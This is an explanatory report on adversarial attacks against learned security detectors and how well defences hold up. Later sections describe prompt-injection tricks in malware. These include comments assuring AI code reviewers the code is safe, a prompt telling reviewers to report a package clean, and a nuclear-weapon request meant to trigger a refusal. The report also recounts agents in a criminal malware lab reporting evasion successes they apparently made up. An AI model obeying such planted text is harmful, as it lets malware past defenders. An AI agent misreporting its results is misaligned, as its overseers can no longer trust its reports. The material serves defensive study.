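One distance band where a hiding attack rarely works is enough to make it fail. When the attackers knew the detector, FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within five metres but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres, and that low rate alone nearly guarantees that the car stores the sign. The formula has the opposite effect for false signs. Against a known detector, the SIB study's false-sign attack averaged only about a third of the 87% success rate of its hiding attack, but the estimated system-level rates are 88% for the false sign and 45% for hiding.

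However, memory can't fully explain why the attacks on the commercial cars failed. The one car without memory withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the one car that the attacks defeated had memory. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the evidence for the advantage of false signs comes from the formulas and research models.

The formulas also suggest that driving at 5 mph made the test harder for the attackers, a point the researchers don't raise. With a detection distance of 30 metres, a storage time of half a second and an attack that succeeds 90% of the time in every band, a car travelling at 30 mph has about 4.5 chances to store the sign, and SysHA is 62%. At 5 mph, it has about 27 chances, and SysHA is 6%. The 6.67% may therefore understate what the same patterns would achieve on a road.

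### When several layers fail together

Memory and tracking protect a system by combining repeated readings from the same sensor. A system can also layer different defences, as antivirus products do when they catch a file that the scanner missed once it runs. Suppose a warehouse has a camera, a motion sensor and a guard. In separate tests, 40% of intrusion attempts get past the camera, 30% past the motion sensor and 20% past the guard.

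If the three fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024

or 24 attempts in 1,000. But the separate tests don't show that the failures are independent. If the 200 attempts in 1,000 that beat the guard are among those that beat the camera and the motion sensor, all 200 succeed, a rate of 20%. That is the upper limit, because no more attempts can pass all three layers than pass the strictest one. At the other extreme, the attempts that beat the camera might all be ones that the motion sensor or the guard stops, and then none would succeed.

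The correct calculation multiplies conditional rates: the share of attempts that pass the camera, the share of those that also pass the motion sensor, and the share of attempts passing both that also get past the guard. If those shares are 40%, 50% and 60%, the result is 12%, five times the estimate that assumes independence. Measuring these shares requires sending the same attempts through the whole system.

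Layers often share weaknesses. Fog impairs both a camera and a guard's eyesight, and an attack on one learned model often works on another. An adaptive attacker also looks for inputs that beat every layer at once. Shen and colleagues list attacks that use specially shaped objects against driving systems that combine a camera with lidar. However, one defence they reviewed, which compares objects detected by lidar with those detected by a pair of cameras, caught even attacks on both at once. It couldn't keep up with the sensors' frame rate, so in that form it would be too slow for a moving car.

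The 2.4% is also a rate per attempt. An intruder who can come back the next night has more than one chance.

### Other routes into the system

A low attack success rate for one component does not measure the risk from attacks that bypass it. Shen and colleagues reviewed an attack on traffic-light recognition that uses fake satellite-navigation signals and leaves the camera image unchanged. Making the image model perfectly robust to altered pictures would not stop this attack. The tracker attack by Jia and colleagues, described earlier, also defeats a component meant to make up for the detector's mistakes.

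Research covers these routes unevenly. Only 11% of the attacks in the review relied on access to the vehicle's software, for example through malware or a hidden flaw planted in the model during training. None targeted the components that predict other road users' movements or plan the car's path. The review also lists two channels that nobody had studied in this context: the updates that tell driverless cars about roadworks and other changes to the map, and the link through which a remote operator can take control of a stranded car. An attacker will probably choose the easiest route, which researchers may not have measured.

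A system can withstand attacks that usually deceive one of its components, and it can be insecure even if those attacks rarely succeed. To find out whether it is secure, testers have to decide what the system must achieve and then try to prevent that by any route open to the attacker.

### Defining penetration by the objective

Security testers have traditionally called a system penetrated when they gain something they shouldn't have, such as a password, a restricted file or control of a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this definition misses attacks on systems governed by learned models. Their example is an assistant that helps a company's security staff sort alerts. Without breaking into a server, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it.

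They therefore call a system penetrated when an attacker, within a stated threat model, can realistically make its learned models behave in a way that defeats an operational objective. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system must maintain even under attack. It must be specific enough for a tester to tell whether an attack has succeeded. "The assistant must not close a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation" is specific enough, but "the assistant should be reliable" is too vague. Breaking into a server still counts as one of several ways to violate an objective.

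The proposal distinguishes five possible test results. The table applies them to the traffic-sign experiments, assuming the objective is for the simulated car to stop at the sign or for the commercial car to display it.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack violates the objective | The two patterns that kept a stop sign off one car's display in every drive |
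| Conditional penetration | The attack works only under certain conditions | The original FTE pattern, which made the simulated car run the sign only when it braked gently |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The attack changes the model's behaviour, but the objective holds | The SIB pattern, which hid the sign from YOLO v3 at long range while the car still stopped |
| Failure unrelated to security | The model errs without an attacker | YOLO v2 missing unaltered signs beyond 20 metres |
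| No observed penetration | The attacks tested did not violate the objective | The 28 combinations that failed on commercial cars |

Behavioural susceptibility is a useful category for recording weaknesses that another component currently compensates for. The SIB pattern was harmless to a car that stops in 15 metres, but an engineer who later fits weaker brakes or allows a higher speed would need to know about it.

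The proposal is conceptual and contains no measurements, and whether a system counts as penetrated depends largely on who writes the objective. Two patterns penetrated one of the four commercial cars if the objective is to display every stop sign, but nobody has shown a penetration if the objective is to prevent collisions, because the driver may see the sign and brake. A manufacturer could make a product look secure by choosing an objective that is hard to violate, and a tester could make it look insecure by choosing one that is easy to violate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to set the objectives before testing begins, at least where failure would be serious. That prevents testers from changing the objectives afterwards, but it doesn't settle which objective is right.

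## Why do the models fail, and do the known defences hold?

The models fail because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that an attacker can change without changing the threat. The known defences give only partial protection. In one experiment on small photographs, a widely used defence called adversarial training raised a model's accuracy under attack from less than 1% to 62%, but accuracy fell to 14% when the attacker could make changes twice as large. Mathematical guarantees cover every attack within set limits, but those limits are still narrow.

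### Patterns that predict the label

Suppose harmless programs in a vendor's collection often contain the licence text of a large software company, and malicious ones rarely do. A model that treats this text as a sign of harmlessness will make fewer mistakes, both on the training files and on new files from the same sources. But the text has no effect on what a program does, so a malware author can paste it into a malicious file with almost no effort. A test on ordinary files won't reveal this weakness, because the correlation still holds there.

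In Kaspersky's experiment, changing only the features that record a file's text hid most of the malware the model had caught.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define the difference between fragile and dependable patterns. Let y be +1 for a harmful input and −1 for a harmless one, and let f(x) be a feature scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

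average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

average of [min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

The absence of the licence text is useful in this sense, but not robustly useful. Ordinary training lowers the model's average loss without regard to whether a useful feature is also robustly useful.

### How small changes add up

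An attacker can also succeed by changing many inputs slightly, even when no single input matters much. For example, a detector might compute its score by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of +0.5 or −0.5 and adding the results. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 5.

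If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is then

0.5 × 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.16

The deliberate change is therefore about 32 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Many detectors convert a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Such a detector gives a file with a score of 2.5 a 92% probability of being harmful. The attack reduces that to 8%, while random noise typically leaves it at 91% or more.

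Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits.

The example uses a linear model, but neural networks are not linear. It also assumes that the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can change every input independently. Independent changes are realistic for pixels but not for the features of a working program. A shift of 5 changes the classification only if the original score is within 5 of the threshold, and adding more inputs makes the attack stronger only if the weights don't shrink to compensate.

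Goodfellow and colleagues reply that modern networks are close enough to linear, because engineers design them that way to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of this claim. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the strict version were true, an image and its altered copy would lie on the same piece. The paper refuted this by showing that they lay on different pieces and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. A network could still behave almost linearly across several pieces if the slope changes little between them, so small changes adding up may still be part of the explanation.

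### Fragile features and bugs

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether models use fragile patterns. They took images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and altered each one almost imperceptibly until a trained model put it in the wrong category. They then relabelled the image with that category, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat".

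A new model, trained only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures, correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the normal data. In a harder version, every image in a given category had the same wrong label, so a model that learned from the visible content would consistently choose the wrong category. The new model still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, which therefore contain information that predicts the category.

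This helps explain why attacks transfer, since models trained for the same task tend to learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the most vulnerable to transferred attacks.

Researchers disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than oddities of the dataset. If so, a defender can't remove them without losing something useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful at all, since models should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

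A different explanation is that some altered images exploit an accidental flaw in one particular model. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call them bugs and measure how common they are. They trained four more copies of the attacked model, identical except for their random starting values, and averaged the copies' answers. For an image x and its altered version x′, they calculated

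J = D(x, x′) / D₀

Here D is the distance between the copies' average answers to the two images, and D₀ is the average distance for ordinary images from the two categories involved. If J is near 1, the copies' answers change as they would for a real change of category, so the attack has exploited a pattern in the data. If J is near 0, their answers hardly change, so the attack has found a bug in the original model.

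Both kinds were common when the attacker could make only small changes. When each pixel value could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness steps (3/255), J was below 0.1 for about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary model. At 8/255, the share fell to 0.2%. So the two explanations are compatible, but fragile patterns in the data account for nearly all of a stronger attacker's successes.

A bug is of little use to an attacker who relies on transfer, because other models don't share it. Bugs are also easier to defend against. Crawford and colleagues took images designed to exploit bugs and applied slight random crops, rotations and colour changes, of the kind the model had seen in training. The model then gave the right answer for 86% of them. After the same changes, 95% of the images from a normal attack still fooled it. A defence that randomly transforms its inputs could therefore work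 very well against one set of altered images and barely at all against another.

### Adversarial training

If models fail because ordinary training ignores the attacker, an obvious remedy is to include the attacker in training. Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner part is the evasion attack from the first section, with the same symbols. The outer part adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered inputs. In practice, the computer attacks a small batch of training examples, adjusts the model to classify the altered versions correctly, and repeats this with the next batch. The model changes each time, so each batch needs a new attack. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

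Crawford and colleagues compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of images each model classified correctly without an attack and the share it classified correctly under a 100-step white-box attack, known as robust accuracy.

| Training | No attack | Changes up to 3/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
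| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the defence cut the attack success rate on images that the model would otherwise classify correctly from about 99% to about 30%. It also roughly doubled the error rate on ordinary images, from 5.9% to 12.2%. That would be a serious problem for an antivirus product, which has to keep false alarms extremely rare.

A more robust model isn't necessarily less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier misclassified 0.84% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.94% for the same network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues construct an artificial problem for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it.

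Cleaning the training data would take less computation. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a set of images to contain mainly the patterns that a robust model uses, and a model trained on them in the ordinary way was somewhat robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, their model's robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255, about half that of adversarial training, and only 2.0% at 8/255. The model seemed to have learned fragile patterns again from the cleaned images.

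Adversarial training protects mainly against attacks like those used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model against a fast attack that takes a single gradient step, which cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%. Other researchers then developed attacks that take many small steps (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). Researchers also broke a later defence called defensive distillation.

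The size limit ε is another assumption that an attacker can ignore. Training against slight changes to every pixel doesn't prepare a model for a sticker that changes a few pixels drastically. A malware author can also exceed the limit by adding a large block of harmless-looking content. Developers can train against these attacks too, but only if they anticipate them.

### Why defences need adaptive attackers

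A defence can also appear to work when it blocks the attack's search but leaves the weakness in place. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a standard white-box attack can't use it to choose which pixels to change. The model still misjudges some inputs, and an adaptive attacker can search for them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then testing the resulting image on the real system.

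In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined recently published defences and found that many relied on this effect. Most of those failed against attacks designed to work around it. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did the same with newer defences, whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers but had not adapted the attacks well enough. In 2025 Nasr and co-authors reported that most of the language model defences they examined also failed against attacks tailored to them.

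These re-evaluations show that a developer's own test is weak evidence that a defence works, even when the developer calls the attacker adaptive. The developer has to think of a way to break a defence they want to succeed, while a later attacker can study it for as long as they like. The re-evaluations cover only past defences, so they don't show that every defence fails.

Standardised testing removes some of this bias. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of white-box and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack, on more than 120 image models. In an earlier large-scale comparison, almost every defence had weaknesses that the original tests had missed but AutoAttack found. However, developers can design a defence specifically to withstand a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench therefore flags results that look too good and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

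*Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains what appears to be a copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. Researchers continue to submit new models, so today's best result may be higher. The best model in the table, trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 71.07% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.27%. It misjudged more than a quarter of the images under attack, even though the task had only ten everyday categories and a strict limit on the attacker. The 71% is therefore not an estimate of how accurate a malware detector or a camera at a gate would be under attack.

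### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same under every change of a defined type up to a defined size, however the attacker finds the change. Some certification methods calculate the full range of outputs that such changes could produce. This requires a great deal of memory for large models, so many researchers use randomised smoothing, which works with almost any model.

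Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and asks the model to label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If a large majority of the noisy copies receive the same label, a small change to the original can't overturn the result, because it shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Cullen and colleagues give the size of the guaranteed region as

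r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and p₂ is a cautious upper estimate of the share that receive the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on the normal curve. The radius r is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs.

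Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28,

r = 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.32 covers changes of up to 0.32 / √3,072 per value, or about 1.5 of 255 brightness steps. If the attacker changes only a 10 × 10 pixel square, the radius covers about 4.7 steps per value. A sticker with strong colours would be far outside the guarantee.

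A larger radius is hard to get. More noise increases σ but makes the copies harder to label, which lowers p₁. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the lower estimate p₁ is only 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, so the radius is about 0.62.

### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet imply security. They mainly object that a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If an attacker has already altered a malicious file so that the detector labels it harmless, the detector may issue a certificate for that label. A detector that labelled every file harmless would also receive a certificate for each one. In use, nobody knows the right answer, so an operator can't tell from the certificate whether an input has been attacked.

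Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate for one type of change may not cover another. A slight rotation that a person would barely notice can change thousands of an image's pixel values by large amounts. An attacker who can see a certificate also learns that any successful change must be larger than its radius, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see the certificates. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade customers to neglect other protection.

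They acknowledge the reply that even a partial improvement in security is worth having. Certificates are also useful despite the main objection, because developers can calculate them on test data with known labels. Suppose 600 of 1,000 unaltered test images receive both the right label and a radius of at least 0.3. Then, apart from a small chance of sampling error, even an adaptive attacker who changes each image by 0.3 or less cannot push accuracy on the 1,000 images below 60%.

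The 71% in the RobustBench table is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, since a better attack could lower it, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound. Neither figure covers changes outside the stated limits, so a certificate's value depends on whether real attackers would stay within them. For files, Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements. These fit the threat better, but a malware author who can add thousands of bytes may still exceed the limit.

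### Cross-checking sensors at sea

Defenders can also accept that a model will sometimes fail and check its output against other data, as in the layered systems of the previous section. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, built such a system for an uncrewed research vessel at the University of Plymouth. It combines a camera, radar and AIS (radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity, position and size). Each source has its own learned model, which detects vessels and gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1.

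Three checks then adjust the score. One looks for a matching detection from another source, another compares the positions, and the last compares the ship's declared size with the size of its radar echo. Each check raises the score by a fixed amount if the detection passes and lowers it by the same amount if it fails. If that amount were 0.3, a false ship with an initial score of 0.8 that failed all three checks would drop to zero. The system shows the result to a remote operator and doesn't block anything itself.

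Walter and colleagues tested the system on scenes recorded at sea, to which they added false objects. They report loss, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the correct score, which is zero for a false object. A lower loss means more accurate scores.

| Attack | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels that imitate radar or AIS contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 35% |
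| Misleading patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | 29% |

Most of these percentages can't be converted into attack success rates, because the researchers didn't set a score above which a false ship counts as accepted. The exceptions are the rows with zero loss, where the system gave no confidence to any false object. For single false signals, that means no successes in 100 scenes, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

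The headline 100% reduction for false signals applies only when there is a single false signal. With three, most of the benefit disappeared, perhaps because false signals can confirm one another. JPEG compression, a much simpler defence that discards fine detail, did better against altered pixels, cutting the loss by 61%. But its results varied more from scene to scene, and Walter and colleagues warn that it can also erase small, distant vessels. Adversarial training cut the loss from camera patches by only 22%.

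The attackers in these experiments did not adapt to the defence. The patch attack used full knowledge of the camera model but was optimised only against that model. The pixel attack raised the scores of the radar and AIS models without accounting for the checks that followed. Neither attack was designed to maximise the final score. Patches probably caused zero loss because there was no matching radar or AIS contact, which an adaptive attacker would try to supply.

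Walter and colleagues had already seen a version of that attack succeed. A false AIS message reporting a tanker next to a real buoy could deceive a simpler system that only combined the sources, because the buoy produced a radar echo. They added the size check because a buoy's echo is too small for a tanker. An attacker could respond by using a larger object or claiming to be a smaller ship. The researchers accept that the system can always be defeated, and aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

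The checks also nearly tripled processing time, from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds. In 300 scenes without an attack, the average loss fell from 0.17 to 0.12, but the largest errors grew, so the checks probably reduced confidence in some real vessels. An attacker might be able to exploit this, though the study didn't measure it. Jamming the radar or suppressing AIS messages could leave a real ship without confirmation, and the checks would then lower the system's confidence in it.

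## Do real attackers exploit these weaknesses?

Real attackers do get past learned detectors, but the documented cases involve simpler methods than researchers use. In one month of 2022, a commercial phishing detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages. Researchers who studied these pages found unfamiliar designs and old tricks, but no sign of the optimisation methods common in research papers. Since 2025, attackers have also planted text in malware to mislead language models that inspect code, and at least one criminal group has used AI agents to test malware against commercial products. The companies that discovered these newer attempts have not shown that any defeated a commercial product.

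### Phishing pages that escaped a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers subvert learned systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against the kinds of attack studied in research. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an input optimised to deceive a model.

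A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its working phishing detector, which uses deep learning. About 9,000 pages from July 2022 lay close to the detector's threshold, so human analysts had to check them. The vast majority resembled nothing in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. They also examined a small part of the remainder and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Those pages used simple tricks that phishers have known for decades. For example, a detector that identifies brands by their logos has nothing to compare if a page leaves the logo out. Two of the researchers later presented 11 such tactics in a talk, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023).

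The way the company collected the pages limits what we can learn from them. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind at a company it calls Sigma. The detector compares a picture of each page with pictures of well-known brands' websites and calculates its confidence that the page imitates one of them. The system blocks the page if the confidence is high and treats it as harmless if the confidence is low. Pages in between go to analysts, and users can see them in the meantime. An attack that pushed the confidence low enough would never reach the analysts, so a study of uncertain pages would miss the most successful attacks. It might still include pages from attackers who stopped as soon as the confidence fell below the blocking threshold.

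A phishing page that escapes the detector also has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed screenshots of such pages to 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing. Some well-crafted pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised others. Most of the pages Sigma supplied were poorly crafted, so more pages escape the detector than would fool their victims.

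### Simple methods and research methods

Attackers have good reasons to use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers that combine learned models with other techniques. The first layers stop high-volume attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. Because the verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, a spammer may never learn why the system flagged a message, or whether a learned model was involved.

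The effort and expense of an attack also matter, and researchers usually measure them in queries. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models, published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

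Other researchers have taken up the objection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. It sets out why such cases may carry little risk: the attack would not serve a real attacker's goals, ordinary security measures would largely prevent it, or academics carried it out without malice. (The Cylance bypass described earlier was also the work of researchers, though at a company.)

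*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders do not have the model, cannot easily query it, and have to work with features that constrain one another. The paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, so it adds an argument but no new evidence.

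An evasion attack does not need gradients, which weakens the objection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Song and colleagues used a similar method to get 24% to 42% of detected files past four commercial scanners. The phishing study is therefore good evidence that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, but the published attack success rates are still relevant.

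### Misleading comments in malicious code

Some security companies now use language models to inspect code, and attackers can try to fool these models without using any mathematics. The model reads the file as text, so it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. In March 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs small programs called Workers for its customers, found a script containing thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI reviewers. The comments, which have no effect when a program runs, said in several languages that the code was safe.

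Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. The staff took 100 Workers that the company's blocking rules had already identified as malicious or abusive, about half of them phishing pages. They made 23 variants of each, scattering up to 1,000 reassuring comments through the code, and asked seven unnamed models for a verdict. The total was 18,400 calls. (One call per model and variant would make 16,100, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference.)

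The models flagged 67.3% of the Workers on average when no comments were added. The rate fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, and rose to between 98% and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can make a model more likely to judge a file harmless, while many comments expose the attacker.

However, those percentages come from different mixtures of files. Twenty comments may be a large part of a small file but less than 1% of a big one, and the models missed most big files anyway. Sorting the Workers by size makes the comparison fairer:

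| Size of Worker | Number of Workers | Detected, no comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighted by the number of Workers, the average detection rate was about 67% both without comments and with 20 comments, but the effect varied by model. Twenty comments cut one model's detection rate from 90% to 67% and raised another's from 65% to 75%. An attacker who doesn't know which model will check the file therefore can't tell whether adding comments will help.

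The reversal at high volumes is better supported, although it is smaller than a reader would expect from the 99% figure. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more Workers than they had originally, and the average share flagged across models rose from 68% to about 75%.

File size mattered far more than comments. Detection fell to between 12% and 18% when harmful code was inside very large files, typically among legitimate software libraries. Even the model with the largest capacity could process only 2.8 MB, so no model read any file over 3 MB in full. Cloudflare says that harmless code also diluted the models' attention when the harmful lines were in the part they read. However, the models still flagged about 70% of the ten Workers between 1 and 3 MB, which suggests that the unread code was the bigger problem.

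These are all component-level results, and Cloudflare's own rules had already caught all 100 Workers. The test included no harmless Workers, so it could not measure the false alarm rate. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model sees the code, which is easy, but deciding which parts of a huge file to show the model is harder.

At 1,000 comments, two of the more advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. An automated system that blocks a file only after a clear "malicious" verdict might then let it through, even though the model had not classified it as safe.

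### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

In August 2026 the antivirus company ESET reported that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that downloads further malware. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), the apparent aim was to make a language model inspecting the script refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

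ESET treats this as an attempt, and infers from the comment that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. ESET does not show that the target had one, or that any scanner stopped reading. The comment also did not keep the operation secret, since Ukraine's computer emergency response team had described the chain of infection in July, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

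ESET lists related tricks in software packages that attackers published for programmers to download. One package contained a prompt telling any AI reviewer to report it as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's capacity before it reached the harmful part. Cloudflare's results on large files suggest that the second trick is more dangerous, at least when a scanner doesn't remove repetition first.

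Text aimed at AI reviewers was evidently rare in malware. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, covers 84 malware samples with such text from January 2025 to July 2026, or between four and five a month. The samples belong to four malware families. For comparison, the EMBER2024 dataset alone contains 3.2 million files, including harmless ones. The two collections used different methods, so dividing one number by the other would not give a reliable share.

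The true number is probably higher than 84, because Talos can count only samples it obtains and recognises. But the text must be readable to influence a model, and Fetterman argues that defenders can therefore always detect it. This makes the technique easier to count than most forms of evasion, provided someone searches for the right wording.

The trick spreads easily. The earliest of the four families, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, contained a comment describing it as a prime number generator. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Copying it takes almost no effort, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works.

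In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The model is only one part of a security product, so misleading it may not defeat the product. None of Cloudflare, ESET or Fetterman identifies a commercial product that such text defeated in a real attack.

### A criminal laboratory for testing malware

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* (June 2026) describes a more systematic effort. Sophos sells endpoint products, which watch what programs do on a computer and intervene if it looks malicious. The company noticed that an unfamiliar computer registered in a customer's account had set off alerts about files in a test folder. The computer was part of a laboratory for developing malware that could evade the products of Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

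The laboratory included one virtual machine running Sophos's product, one running CrowdStrike's, and one with neither, as a control. AI agents read published security research, extracted techniques, prepared tests and wrote up the results. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. The attackers used the project's central malware generator to build nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. People still directed the work and reviewed the results between rounds.

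The agents first reported a high failure rate, then, after several rounds of changes, reported that almost every module got past the products. Sophos said the laboratory's recorded output does not necessarily support that claim. Rafe Pilling, the company's director of threat intelligence, is quoted in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* as saying that the language models had probably made some of it up. The criminals apparently had the same problem as researchers who rely on an inaccurate judge of success.

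Sophos links the laboratory to known ransomware attacks and data theft by an unnamed group that was still active. Sophos does not show that the tested modules got past a victim's defences in those attacks. We know from the alerts that Sophos's product caught some of the files, but not what share. Sophos also has an interest in casting doubt on claims that its product failed, and outsiders can't check the laboratory's records.

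Fast production doesn't guarantee evasion either. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found seven versions of one malicious program built within six days, and it takes that pace as a sign of AI assistance. The company's file analysis service classified all seven as malware. However, the company was reporting on its own product and could count only the versions it had found.

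The laboratory case was one of four that Sophos added to its yearly review from other investigations. Among the incidents its response service handled from July 2025 to June 2026, Sophos tagged 86 for AI involvement and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. The 34 include any use of AI, not just attempts to evade detectors.

### Why cheaper attempts matter

A laboratory like this can help a criminal group even if the AI agents never discover a better technique. Suppose each new variant of a malicious program has an independent 2% chance of getting past a product. A group that can afford ten variants has an 18% chance that at least one works. If variants become ten times cheaper, the same budget pays for 100, and the chance rises to 87%, even though the attack success rate per attempt is still 2%.

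The average cost of one working variant is

c / p

where c is the cost of an attempt and p is its chance of success. If an attempt takes $200 worth of skilled labour and succeeds 2% of the time, a working variant costs $10,000 on average. If AI agents reduce the cost of an attempt to $5, it costs $250. To save as much without cheaper attempts, the group would have to raise its success rate from 2% to 80%. (The dollar figures are invented, since Sophos doesn't report what the laboratory cost.)

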